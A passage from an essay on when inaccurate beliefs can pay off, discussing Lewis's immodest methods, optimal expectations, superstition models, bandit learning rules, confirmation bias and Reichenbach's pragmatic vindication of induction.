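| 1 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Her own credence does best when she is offered tickets at every price. If she is offered only one ticket, her credence ties with every other credence above 0.4, so she has no reason to change it but also no reason to prefer it to certainty.

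David Lewis had named this kind of self-assessment in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of letting evidence determine one's credences. Lewis says that a method *recommends* whichever method it estimates to be the most accurate, and that it is *immodest* if it recommends itself. He compared choosing a method to choosing among consumer magazines that rank one another. If a magazine advised its readers to buy a rival, they could not keep trusting it completely, because trusting it would mean taking its advice. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust.

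Whatever bets a person faces, she can't expect to gain by choosing according to a credence other than her own. If her credence is 0.6, she already picks the option that looks best given 0.6. Using a different credence would lead her either to the same option or to one she considers no better.

Plain distance breaks this pattern because it penalizes the credence itself. If the penalty had applied to the number the forecaster *announced* instead, she could have announced certainty and gone on believing 0.7. She would have used her credence to choose the announcement with the lowest expected penalty, and would have had no reason to change it. Like the bribe for believing that 2+2=5, a penalty on a credence can favour a belief that the believer herself regards as inaccurate.

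Immodesty is not enough to make a method good. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees that it is. Someone who always expects the future to reverse the past can likewise take her past failures as a sign that she is about to succeed. The sailor's credence of 0.9 is also immodest. He expects a loss of 0.045 from it and 0.365 from a credence of 0.1, when the real figures are the reverse. Under a proper scoring rule, his superstition is no more self-undermining than an accurate credence. The loss he actually suffers counts against him, but he won't discover it by consulting his own expectations.

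Lewis had hoped that the test might select a single method. He applied it to a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which a person adds some imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to her real ones. Suppose she draws one black ball from a bag of black and white balls. If she adds one imaginary ball of each colour, her credence that the next ball is black is 2/3. If she adds none, she becomes certain of it. Measuring accuracy by squared errors about proportions, Lewis calculated that for any given sample, exactly one method in the family is immodest. But when the sample is empty or all of one kind, that method is the one that adds nothing, and he thought it clearly unreasonable to become certain after seeing one ball. In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, Spielman disputed the calculation and held that, once it is corrected, every admissible method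 in the family passes the test, which would make the test useless for choosing between them.

Lewis kept the test but proposed changing the measure of accuracy, partly because the old measure had selected a bad method. A pragmatist has less freedom to do this. Her measure has to reflect the decisions she will face, so she can't replace it just because she dislikes its results. If those decisions are too few to distinguish a sensible credence from a silly one, she has to accept that the two credences are equally useful to her.

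### What comfort adds

Levinstein considers only the benefits that beliefs bring through decisions. For simplicity, he leaves out others, such as the pleasure of feeling sure that your colleagues are fond of you. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) builds an economic model around that kind of pleasure. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so an investor who expects to be rich next year is happier this year. But in the model she also invests according to what she expects, so she can't enjoy expecting riches while investing as if they were unlikely. If she is too optimistic, she invests badly.

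They define a person's well-being as her average happiness over her life, where her happiness at any time includes her expectations of the future. Her optimal beliefs are those that maximize this average. In the simplest version, she invests in one period and gets the result in the next. Half of her well-being comes from anticipating the result, which depends on her own credences, and half comes from the result itself, which depends on the real probabilities. Her beliefs affect both halves because they determine how she invests.

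Accurate beliefs are almost never optimal in this model. An investor with accurate credences chooses the best investment, and a small bias leads her to a slightly different one that is almost as good, just as a short step from the top of a rounded hill barely lowers you. But her pleasure in looking forward grows in proportion to her optimism. Economists call this gain first-order and the loss from a worse investment second-order, which means that the gain is always larger when the bias is small enough.

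A simplified version of the model makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose the real chance of success is 0.6, and a credence of *x* brings 0.1*x* in pleasant anticipation. Suppose also that the loss from worse decisions is (*x* − 0.6)²/2, the extra loss that an inaccurate credence brought Alice when she could be offered tickets at any price. The person does best with the credence that maximizes 0.1*x* − (*x* − 0.6)²/2. The slope of this expression is 0.1 − (*x* − 0.6), which is zero at *x* = 0.7.

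| Credence | Extra anticipation | Cost in decisions | Net gain over 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00095 |
| 0.65 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
| 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.080 | −0.040 |

At 0.61, she gains twenty times as much from anticipation as she loses through her decisions. By 0.80 the gain is gone, and being certain leaves her clearly worse off than being accurate would.

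The best credence also depends on how much her decisions matter. It would be 0.61 if they mattered ten times as much, and 1 if they mattered a quarter as much. Brunnermeier and Parker likewise find that beliefs become more rational as mistakes do more harm, and they say that this fits experiments in which people are most optimistic when their answers don't affect what they are paid. In the simplified version, though, some bias remains however much the decisions matter. If nothing the widow does depends on whether her husband is near, she gets the most comfort from being certain that he is.

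Dread reverses the bias, so the best credence is lower than the real chance. If worry lowers a belief's value by 0.1 for each unit of credence in some disaster, and the real chance of the disaster is 0.6, the best credence is 0.5. Agreeableness therefore counts against the sailor's frightening belief about gulls, even without any record of storms. But it also favours underestimating real dangers, which is what harms the man with a lump in his neck.

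The full model has stranger results than a small shift from 0.6 to 0.7. Its investors may buy an asset that loses money on average if it offers a small enough chance of a large enough gain, as a lottery ticket does. In one example, an asset has a 0.75 chance of doing well, and everyone can buy it or bet against it. If they all had accurate credences, nobody would trade. With optimal beliefs, 78% of them have a credence of 0.82 and buy, while the other 22% have a credence of 0.38 and bet against it. Both groups are equally well off. *Optimal illusions and decisions under risk* (2005) finds that in a similar investment problem, the optimal beliefs allow for only two possible returns, however many there really are.

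Brunnermeier and Parker point out that betting at racetracks fits this pattern, since bets on horses with long odds return less on average. Other theories can explain the same bets, for instance as a result of people giving too much weight to small probabilities. The model also leaves out disappointment, which would be a further drawback of optimism for many people.

Comfort can also make Good's theorem fail. In the model, a person can be better off without free information that would improve her decisions, because it would spoil a pleasant expectation. Brunnermeier and Parker give the example that people can enjoy imagining their birthday presents for longer if nobody tells them what they are getting. If happiness did not depend on expectations, accurate beliefs would be optimal.

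The people in the model don't choose their beliefs or know that they are biased. An unconscious process sets their credences once, using the real probabilities. Someone who tried to apply the standard to herself would get a different result. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.6, calculates that 0.7 would be best, and adopts it. Now 0.7 looks accurate to her, so she takes the penalty for inaccuracy at a credence *x* to be (*x* − 0.7)²/2, and the best credence appears to be 0.8. At 0.8 it appears to be 0.9, and at 0.9 it appears to be 1. Certainty is the only credence at which her calculation no longer favours a higher one, and its score in the table is 0.04 lower than that of the accurate credence she began with.

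She might avoid this by remembering that the real chance was 0.6, but then her credence would not really be 0.7. To benefit from the bias, she needs someone else to supply it. A doctor who knew that the chance of recovery was 0.6 could tell her 0.7, and she would be happier and choose almost as well. This would stop working if she learned that the doctor always added 0.1, because she would subtract it.

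## Why superstitions can pay, and why some survive experience

Learners can also pick up errors from their own rewards, rather than from a doctor. In 1948 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in cages where a machine delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Most of them developed odd routines. According to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, these included turning counterclockwise about the cage, tossing the head, and stepping or hopping from side to side. Skinner thought the food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing just before the food came, so the bird was more likely to be doing the same thing when food came again. He called the routines superstitious and compared them to human superstitions.

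A bird that hops all the time never learns what happens when it stands still. Even after Skinner stopped feeding one such bird, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it gave up.

Later experiments weakened Skinner's explanation. In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag published a repeat of his experiment in which they recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Soon after eating, the birds turned, paced and did other things, but nearly all of them began to peck as the next delivery approached. If accidental rewards had shaped their behaviour, different birds should have had different habits at that moment. Pecking also replaced whatever the birds had been doing when the first deliveries came, although the food should have strengthened that earlier behaviour. *Making Animals Alcoholic* recounts another objection, from the psychologist John Falk. His animals drank straight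 after each food pellet, whereas on Skinner's theory the rewarded behaviour has to come before the food.

Pigeons can also distinguish results they caused from results that came at random. Inside Science describes work from the 1970s in which Peter Killeen tested this ability and found that pigeons did as well as people who made the same judgements. So Skinner's birds may not have mistaken their hopping for a cause.

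### When false alarms pay

Even an animal that judges causes well can benefit from acting as if two events are connected when they usually aren't. In *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, Foster and Kokko (2008) ask when natural selection will favour treating one event as the cause of another. Let *p* be the chance that the two events are connected, *b* the benefit of responding if they are, and *c* the loss from responding, whether or not they are. Responding benefits the animal on average when *p* × *b* > *c*.

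Inside Science illustrates the model with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat. Suppose cats cause 5 in 100 rustles, the mouse loses 2 units in energy and missed feeding each time it runs, and running from a real cat saves it 100. Then *p* × *b* is 5, which is more than 2, so the mouse should always run. Over 100 rustles, it runs unnecessarily 95 times but still ends up 300 units ahead of a mouse that stays put.

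Mistakes are most common when a connection is weak but still just worth acting on. If cats caused 3 of every 100 rustles, the mouse would still do better to run each time, and 97 of every 100 flights would be mistaken. If cats caused 90, only 10 flights would be mistaken. If cats caused only one, the mouse would do better to stay where it was, so it would never flee by mistake.

Foster and Kokko also show that selection can favour treating two events as connected when they never are. Suppose the mouse hears dry leaves as often as grass, and no cat ever walks on the leaves. If the mouse can't distinguish the two sounds, cats cause 2.5 in 100 of the sounds it hears, and running from all of them still gains it 100 units over 200 sounds. A mouse that could tell the sounds apart would ignore the leaves and gain 300.

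The mouse does not need a false belief to run. A mouse with an accurate credence of 0.05 that there is a cat would also run, just as the castaway could light her fire on the mere chance of a ship. The model therefore supports acting on weak evidence. It supports a false belief only in a creature that has no easier way to produce the same behaviour, and people often have an easier way.

Meeting the condition is also not enough to justify the sailor's fear of gulls. Suppose that a storm follows one gull sighting in ten, and that he loses 50 if he meets a storm at sea and 3 if he spends a day in harbour. Staying in harbour when he sees a gull then satisfies the inequality, since the expected loss from sailing is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 3. But if storms are just as common on days without gulls, the same calculation implies that he should stay in harbour every day. If he instead loses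 8 by staying in harbour, he should sail every day. In both cases, the gull makes no difference to what he should do. He can gain by heeding a sign only if it is correlated with the danger, or if he can't distinguish it from something else that is.

### Lucky golf balls

A superstition might still help the sailor if it made him sail better. James's climber was more likely to survive her leap if she felt confident, and a lucky charm might give people the same sort of confidence.

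In 2010 the psychologist Lysann Damisch and two colleagues reported an experiment that seemed to confirm this. They asked 28 German students to take ten golf putts each from one metre. The experimenter told some that their ball had so far turned out to be lucky, and the rest that everyone had used it. The first group holed 65% of their putts and the second 48%. In further experiments, students did better at memory and word games if they had their lucky charms with them. They also felt more confident and worked at the word game for longer.

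Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014), in *Replication of the Superstition and Performance Study*, repeated the putting experiment with 124 American students. They consulted Damisch about the procedure, registered their plan in advance, and lengthened the putt to 150 centimetres because their students found the original distance too easy. The group with the "lucky" ball did only 2% better than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

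They then tried a stronger version with 111 people. Participants drew a ball from a velour sack, and those who drew one with a green clover on it heard "Wow! You get to use the lucky ball". This group did 2.5% better, but again the difference could easily be chance. Across both experiments, the average difference was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 in the original. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 0.30, so a small benefit is still possible, but even at the top of that range it would be less than one extra successful putt in ten.

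People with lucky balls reported feeling luckier, so the manipulation did work in that respect. In the first experiment, only 42 of the 66 people in the lucky group mentioned luck when asked on a questionnaire what the researcher had said to them. Some of the others explained afterwards that they thought she had gone off script and didn't want to get her into trouble. Excluding everyone who failed this check made no real difference to the result.

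Other evidence is mixed. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell mention that golfers in one experiment putted better with a club they believed had belonged to a famous player, while superstitions about prayer did not improve people's scores on a reasoning test. When they combined all the studies, the average benefit was 0.40 standard deviations, but the results varied too much for that figure to mean much, and the studies with the strongest designs found no effect. Replication Index's *Too good to be true* (2016) reanalysed the experiments by Damisch's team and found signs of bias, possibly because the team had run more studies than it reported. FORRT's *Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting* records that a 2025 study failed to replicate the related finding that raising people's expectations improves their putting.

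So there is little good evidence that lucky charms make anyone perform better, however agreeable it is to feel lucky.

### The river and the lightning

Some superstitions may do more for society than for the people who hold them. Under the second law in the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, a man accused of something nobody could prove had to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death for making a false charge, and the accused man took the accuser's house. The law seems to rest on the belief that the river is more likely to drown the guilty than the innocent.

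Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask why anyone would need such an elaborate procedure. If people will believe that about a river, a ruler could teach them that lightning strikes criminals, which would deter crime just as well without judges or witnesses. They answer that reasonable people would soon learn the truth about lightning but might never learn the truth about the river.

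They model this as a game between a suspect and a witness. The suspect chooses whether to commit a crime. If he does, the witness can accuse him or falsely accuse someone else, and whoever she accuses goes into the river. The river drowns the guilty and the innocent equally often, but the witness believes that it never drowns the innocent. The model's conditions hold, for example, if punishment is worth −100 to anyone who receives it, the crime is worth 20 to the criminal, a false accusation is worth 10 to the witness (perhaps because she has an enemy), and the river drowns half the people who go in.

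| What the witness does | Result she expects | Real average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuses the criminal | −50 | −50 |
| Accuses someone innocent | −90 | −40 |

The witness tells the truth because she thinks lying would leave her 40 worse off, although it would in fact leave her 10 better off. Since she is honest, a criminal can expect 20 − 50 = −30, so he does better not to commit the crime. If witnesses lied, he would keep his 20 and someone else would go into the river.

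In Fudenberg and Levine's model, people are rational, live for a long time, and care about their futures. Elders teach them the superstition when they are young, but they all keep some doubt. Take a young man who has learned that lightning strikes every criminal and thinks there is a 10% chance that this is false. His first crime has an expected value of 0.9 × (−80) + 0.1 × 20 = −70. But if he gets away with it, he will know that he can gain 20 from every later crime. Before he tries, that prospect is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 for each later opportunity, so the experiment is worthwhile if he expects more than 35 of them, which a thief might have within a couple of months.

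If the witness also has a 10% doubt about her superstition, a false accusation has an expected value of −85, 35 worse than telling the truth. Even if one test would settle the question, the expected gain from learning the answer is only 0.1 × 10 = 1 for each crime she witnesses later, so she too would need more than 35 later opportunities. But she can give evidence only when someone else commits a serious crime in front of her, and serious crimes are rare because witnesses are honest, so she may never get even a second opportunity.

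In normal play of this game, nobody commits crimes. A crime is one step away from normal play, and a false accusation is two steps away, because it can happen only after a crime. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, in a class of simple games, patient learners can keep false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away. The learners will find out about anything closer, because they can test it whenever they like. In an earlier version of the argument, *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi* (2004), Fudenberg and Levine concluded that Hammurabi's law contains as much superstition as patient, rational learning allows.

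The result depends on the river being dangerous to accusers. In a version of the game without the river, the court believes the witness, who knows she risks nothing by lying. She lies whenever she can, which makes crime worthwhile.

The model has several limits, most of which Fudenberg and Levine discuss. A witness who could arrange the crimes herself, like the doctor they mention who murders his wife and blames a one-armed man, would have as many opportunities to experiment as the thief. A false accuser also tends to lose credibility, as would a customer who repeatedly claimed to find severed fingers in her chili, so experiments would be even rarer. But if enough crimes and false accusations happened for other reasons, such as anger or drink, people would learn the truth about the river by accident. Someone who drowns cannot learn anything, so the "individuals" in the model have to be something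 like families or gangs, which remember what happened to their members.

Better records might not have helped much either. What happened in the river officially settled whether the accused was guilty, so a clerk reviewing a century of cases would have found everyone who drowned recorded as guilty. Only the false accusers knew that some of them were innocent, and they had good reason to keep quiet. The sailor's log of gulls and storms would at least have recorded storms he could recognise independently of the gulls.

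This case is awkward for a pragmatist who wants to exclude superstition. The belief deters crime, and while it succeeds, few people have to go into the river. The witness has no practical reason to test it, since she thinks the test would not be worthwhile. A king who heard enough cases would have more reason to find out, but he would lose his deterrent if people learned the answer. The pragmatist can say that a court that weighed evidence properly would do better. She is probably right, but she then has to show that such a court was available.

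The people in the model learn the superstition from their elders and then rely on their own experience. In real societies, other people's example can keep a superstition going for longer. In the *Behavior and illusions* experiment, superstitious behaviour was short-lived or became less common among people who learned alone. It lasted when newcomers joined a group whose members already behaved that way, the first of them being an accomplice of the experimenters.

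### Giving a bad option another chance

The witness's own choices keep her from learning about the river. Good's theorem, that free evidence is worth having, doesn't apply because her evidence isn't free. Levine's book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* makes the general point that people learn passively from what they do but must experiment to learn the consequences of what they don't do.

This can happen without another person or a river. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.7 on average. She tries each once, and B pays nothing. If she then always picks the option with the higher average so far, she will pick A forever, because A's average stays at 0.5 and B's stays at 0. Three in ten learners who follow this rule will get nothing on their first try of B, and each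 of them will lose an average of 0.2 per round, or about 200 over a thousand rounds. Everything they see afterwards is consistent with their belief that B is worthless, because they pick only A, which keeps paying what they expect.

A rule called UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", avoids this trap by giving a bonus to options that the learner has rarely tried. As *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) describes, she first tries each option once. From then on, she picks the option with the highest value of

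average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of the round and *n* is how often she has tried that option.

| Round | A | B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 + 1.48 = 1.98 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | A |
| 4 | 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | A |
| 5 | 0.5 + 1.04 = 1.54 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | B |

A's bonus shrinks as she uses it, while B's slowly grows. She returns to B in round five, when it has a 70% chance of yielding 1. If it fails again, she tries it a third time in round eight. Because the logarithm grows without limit, she never abandons B for good. *Regulating Greed Over Time in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) works out how many times the rule must return to each option over a given number of rounds. She loses little from these experiments in the long run. *Extended UCB Policies for Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2011) reports that the learner's regret, which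 is how much worse she does than if she had always picked the best option, grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

In round five she treats B as if it were worth 1.79, although its reward can never exceed 1. She doesn't need to believe B is worth that much, which would be absurd. She can think B is probably bad, know she has hardly tried it, and decide to try it again.

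An inaccurate belief could have a similar effect. Suppose she always picks the option with the higher average, but starts by imagining that each has already paid 1 twice. After B fails, she rates it at 2/3. A's rating starts at 0.83 and falls towards 0.5 as she keeps using it, so she returns to B by the seventh round. As she gathers real payouts, the two imaginary ones affect her averages less.

Someone who overrates an option, such as a restaurant, will try it and discover the mistake, but someone who underrates it may avoid it and never find out. People therefore tend to correct a useful error if it leads them to do what would reveal it, and tend to keep it if it stops them from doing so.

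Both cheerful and gloomy beliefs can last because the people who hold them miss the evidence against them. The man with the lump in his neck has a cheerful belief that keeps him away from the doctor who could correct it. The sailor's fear keeps him in harbour. He could still watch the weather from the wall, but he doesn't, which is partly why his belief survives. A mouse that runs from every rustle rarely sees what made the noise, so its false alarms can continue even after the last cat has moved away.

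Other people's decisions can also hide the evidence. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies managers who interview candidates one after another and learn from earlier managers' records. The managers wrongly expect luck to reverse, so they expect a good candidate to follow a bad one. An earlier manager who met a good candidate hired her and stopped, so the records contain runs of bad candidates but no runs of good ones. The managers see more bad runs than they expected and become too pessimistic about the candidate pool.

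A pragmatist has her own reason to prefer errors that further experience would correct, because she expects to gain more once she knows which option is better. This reason is stronger the less she would lose by testing and the more often she could use the answer. With one round left, the learner should take A's certain 0.5 if she thinks B's chance of paying is lower than that. UCB1 would also be a bad rule for choosing which mushrooms to eat, because it is designed for a learner who survives every failure.

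### When confirmation bias pays

Learners can also hold on to an error even when they see evidence against it. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated programs that repeatedly choose between two options and receive the results of both. Each program keeps an estimate *V* of each option's value. When an option gives a result *R*, the program changes that option's estimate to *V* + *α*(*R* − *V*), where *α* sets how much it learns from one result. A program with confirmation bias uses a larger *α* for results that support its choice, meaning good results from the option it chose and bad results from the other.

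The bias doesn't help a program that always picks the option with the higher estimate. Among such programs in a stable environment, one that averaged all past payouts earned about 0.2% more than the best biased one. But when the programs chose noisily, sometimes picking the option they rated lower, the biased ones earned 1.6%, then 4.6%, then 5.5% more than the averaging ones as the noise increased. With still more noise, the choices became nearly random and the advantage disappeared. Lefebvre and colleagues also found that noisy programs gained from the bias when the two options swapped their chances of paying, or when those chances drifted over time.

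The bias helps because it exaggerates the difference between the options, so that noise is less likely to tip the choice the wrong way. As an illustration, let one option pay 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and let a biased program give supporting results three times the weight of opposing ones. The noisy programs pick the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/0.2)), where *d* is its estimate minus the other's. Leaving aside fluctuations from round to round, the programs settle at these values:

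| Program | Estimate of better option | Estimate of worse option | Picks the better one | Average payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy, unbiased | 0.60 | 0.40 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Noisy, biased | 0.80 | 0.20 | 95% | 0.59 |
| Noiseless, unbiased | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Noiseless, biased, stuck on the worse option | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0% | 0.40 |

The last program receives every payout result from both options but still picks the worse one. It gives so little weight to the better option's successes that its estimate for that option never rises above its estimate for the worse one. A noisy program doesn't stay stuck, because it sometimes picks the better option by accident and then gives that option's successes full weight. Few of the simulated programs can have got stuck this way, since the best biased ones lost only 0.2% without noise.

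These results depend on showing the program the payouts of both options. Earlier work that Lefebvre and colleagues cite found that when a program is shown only the payout of the option it chose, optimism helps at some reward probabilities and pessimism at others.

It is also uncertain how strongly people have the bias. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* found it in an experiment where participants saw the payouts of both options. But people also tend to repeat choices out of habit, which can look like a failure to learn from bad results. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed data from the same research, allowing for this habit. The apparent preference for good news then almost disappeared when participants had seen only the payouts of their own choices. In the gambling task in *Learning From Success or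 Failure?*, a preference for good news was associated with worse performance.

Even where the bias helps, it helps with one kind of decision. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* notes that the bias also produces over-optimistic expectations of reward. The noisy, biased program in the table is good at choosing between its two options, but if it had to pay for each turn, it would pay up to 0.80 for a turn worth 0.60. If it could choose without noise, it would earn more with accurate estimates and would not overpay.

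## Justifying a whole method as the best available bet

A learner who prefers one rule to another because it has worked better is assuming that what worked in the past will work in the future. Hume argued that nobody can prove this. We can't prove it by logic, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction, and we can't prove it from experience without already assuming it. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted both points but still thought he could justify induction, the practice of projecting past regularities into the future. He tried to show only that induction will work if any method does. An argument of this kind, which defends a method as the best available bet, is called a vindication.

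A vindication applies to a method rather than a single belief. The bribe gave the shopkeeper a motive for a single belief about a sum. Someone who adopts induction will use it on thousands of questions she hasn't yet faced, so she can't be adopting it because she likes its answers. She also has less to check the method against than she would have for a single belief.

### Induction as a wager

Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, compares our position to that of a gravely ill man. His doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but knows that nothing else could. The man has good reason to agree to the operation, although he has no evidence that it will succeed. The doctor relies on past cases to know that nothing else could save him, so Reichenbach needed an argument about induction that didn't use induction. Such an argument would also avoid the circularity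 of the practical replies to Hume's sceptic, which relied on predictions.

His argument is about frequencies. Suppose someone tosses a coin endlessly, and let *f*ₙ be the share of heads in the first *n* tosses. The series has a limit *p* if, for any margin, however small, *f*ₙ eventually stays within that margin of *p*. The inductive rule is to use the current *f*ₙ as the estimate of the limit. If there is a limit, this estimate must, by definition, eventually come as close to it as we like and stay there. If there is no limit, no rule can find one. For example, if the series runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run doubling in length, the share of heads swings between about a third and two thirds forever.

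| Rule | If a limit exists | If no limit exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the observed frequency | Finds it in the long run | Nothing to find |
| Some other rule | May or may not find it | Nothing to find |

The inductive rule does at least as well as any other in both columns. Reichenbach thought this covered everything we want from induction, since a strict law of nature is just a frequency whose limit is 1.

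The columns simplify the world, because nature can be more or less uniform. *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction* (Shaffer, 2017) attributes this point to the American philosopher Wesley Salmon. Eclipses, for instance, are far more regular than the weather. Shaffer therefore restates the argument with a threshold of uniformity, above which induction does better than chance, and concludes that induction will still succeed if any method does.

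The argument doesn't establish that there is a limit, or how many tosses it would take to get near one. A series could begin with a million heads and the frequency of heads could still have a limit of zero, so every estimate anyone ever makes could be badly wrong. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes, complained that the argument gives us no reason to think any inductive conclusion even likely to be true. Reichenbach agreed. He called the results of induction wagers, and said of the common belief that they will succeed, "As philosophers we know that such a belief is not justifiable." He was still glad that people held the belief, because it leads them to act as they would if they were only betting.

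So his argument justifies a way of acting. A person could follow induction without believing that it will work, just as the castaway could light her fire without believing that it will work.

### Rules that reach the same limit

Many other rules also give estimates that converge to the limit whenever there is one. Suppose someone adds 30/*n* to the observed frequency of heads after *n* tosses. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, she estimates the limit at 0.90. The amount she adds shrinks toward zero as the tosses continue, so her estimates also converge to the limit. The table assumes that the observed frequency of heads stays at 60%.

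| Tosses | Observed frequency | Observed frequency plus 30/*n* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.603 |

Reichenbach knew about these rules. He replied that the choice among them matters little because they all eventually agree, and that the plain rule carries the smallest risk. But people have to act before the rules agree. And adding a correction is riskier only if the observed frequency is likely to be near the limit, which he doesn't show.

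The difficulty is worse than one odd rule suggests, because someone can justify any estimate she likes today by choosing a suitable correction. Suppose the sailor who fears gulls has seen thirty of them on his mast, and storms followed three times. If he adds 24/*n* to the observed frequency, he gets 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and he is as frightened as before. If the frequency stays the same, after 240 gulls he would still put the chance of a storm at 0.2, twice the observed frequency. He could follow this rule all his life and still meet Reichenbach's standard.

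Salmon, Reichenbach's former student, tried to exclude such rules by adding requirements. One was that estimates must behave like probabilities. If we apply the 30/*n* rule to both heads and tails, we get 0.90 for heads and 0.70 for tails after 100 tosses, but the two should add up to 1. Someone using the rule could avoid this by adding 30/*n* to heads and subtracting it from tails, but then she would be treating the two sides of the coin differently for no reason.

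Salmon also required that an estimate not depend on how we describe the outcomes. This requirement counts against the methods that Lewis tested for immodesty, which mix imaginary observations with real ones. Suppose a die has shown a six in 20 of 100 rolls, and we add 30 imaginary rolls. If we spread the imaginary rolls evenly over the six faces, the estimate for a six is 25/130, or 0.19. If we describe each roll only as "six" or "not six" and spread the imaginary rolls evenly over those two outcomes, the estimate is 35/130, or 0.27.

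These requirements exclude many rules, but not all. Suppose someone counts the first toss of a series thirty times and every other toss once. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, she estimates the chance of heads as 0.69 if the first toss was a head and 0.47 if it was a tail. Her estimates for heads and tails always add to 1, don't depend on how she describes the outcomes, and converge to the limit. To exclude her rule, we have to assume that the order of the tosses doesn't matter. That is very plausible for a coin, but it seems to be a claim about coins, and the vindication was supposed to need no such claims.

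### Counter-induction

Reichenbach's argument does exclude some bad methods. A counter-inductor expects the future to reverse the past, so after 60 heads in 100 tosses, she might estimate the limiting frequency of heads at 0.40. If heads keep coming up 60% of the time, her estimate will stay near 0.40. She could find the limit only by luck, for example if it happened to be 0.5.

She will not easily learn this from her failures. Suppose her predictions have made her miss the ferry on 95 of the last 100 days. An ordinary person would conclude that she should stop predicting this way, but her rule implies that a method that has nearly always failed is about to succeed.

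| Past success rate of the method | Success expected by an inductor using it | Success expected by a counter-inductor using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% |

The bottom row shows why self-recommendation is weak evidence for a method. An inductor who has failed 95 times in 100 has reason to distrust her method, while a counter-inductor with the same record gains confidence in hers. A counter-inductor's record gives her reason to distrust her method only when the method has been working. If we accepted every method that never gave its users a reason to abandon it, we would favour methods whose users ignore or misread their failures. Immodesty, which made a forecaster expect her own credence to be the most accurate, had the same weakness.

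Induction can also undermine itself, but it does so when that is useful. An inductor whose predictions go badly has a reason to look for different regularities. This may be a better reason to favor induction than the inductive support it gets from its own successes. The reason isn't neutral, though, since a counter-inductor wouldn't agree that repeated failure is a bad sign.

### The clairvoyant

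Even if induction finds every limit there is, another method might succeed where there is no limit. In the series where each run is twice as long as the last, the share of heads has no limit, so the inductive rule can't find one. But anyone who notices the pattern can predict every toss.

Reichenbach could answer that we should instead count how often the person who noticed the pattern is right. If she always is, the frequency of success in her series of predictions has a limit of 1. An inductor who keeps a record of those predictions will discover this.

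Suppose that a fair coin shows no pattern, but a clairvoyant predicts every toss correctly. The inductor correctly estimates that half the tosses will be heads, but this helps her guess only about half of them correctly. Reichenbach insisted that clairvoyance must be tested by induction. We don't know in advance whether a clairvoyant's estimates will settle on the true limit, and we can find out only by induction. So the inductor should record the clairvoyant's guesses and, once she sees how good he is, bet as he does.

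This is sensible, but it gives induction a smaller role than Reichenbach claimed. The inductor makes worse bets than the clairvoyant until she trusts him, and if he keeps his predictions to himself, she never catches up. Reichenbach's proof guarantees that she will find the limit of the clairvoyant's success rate, but not that she will do as well as he does. Schurz later tried to prove something close to the second claim for predictors whose forecasts she can see.

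### Methods that reason requires

In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, Enoch and Schechter list other methods that, like induction, we can't support with anything more basic: perception, memory, simple logic and inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees footprints in fresh snow and concludes that a person has walked by. A method is *basic* for someone if she uses it to support other methods but has no other method to support it. Wishful thinking could also be someone's basic method, so we need to know what separates good basic methods from bad ones.

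Their answer develops a parable of Reichenbach's. A blind man lost in the mountains finds a path with his stick. It may lead to a precipice, but following it is his only chance of getting out. Enoch and Schechter replace his escape with projects that reason requires us to pursue, such as explaining the world around us, deliberating about what to do and planning for the future. A person may give up chess if she finds that she can't win, but they think she would be irrational to stop trying to make sense of her surroundings. On their account, a person is *prima facie* epistemically justified in using a method as basic if reason requires her to pursue some project and both of these conditions hold:

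1. It is possible for her to succeed in the project by using the method.
2. It is impossible for her to succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

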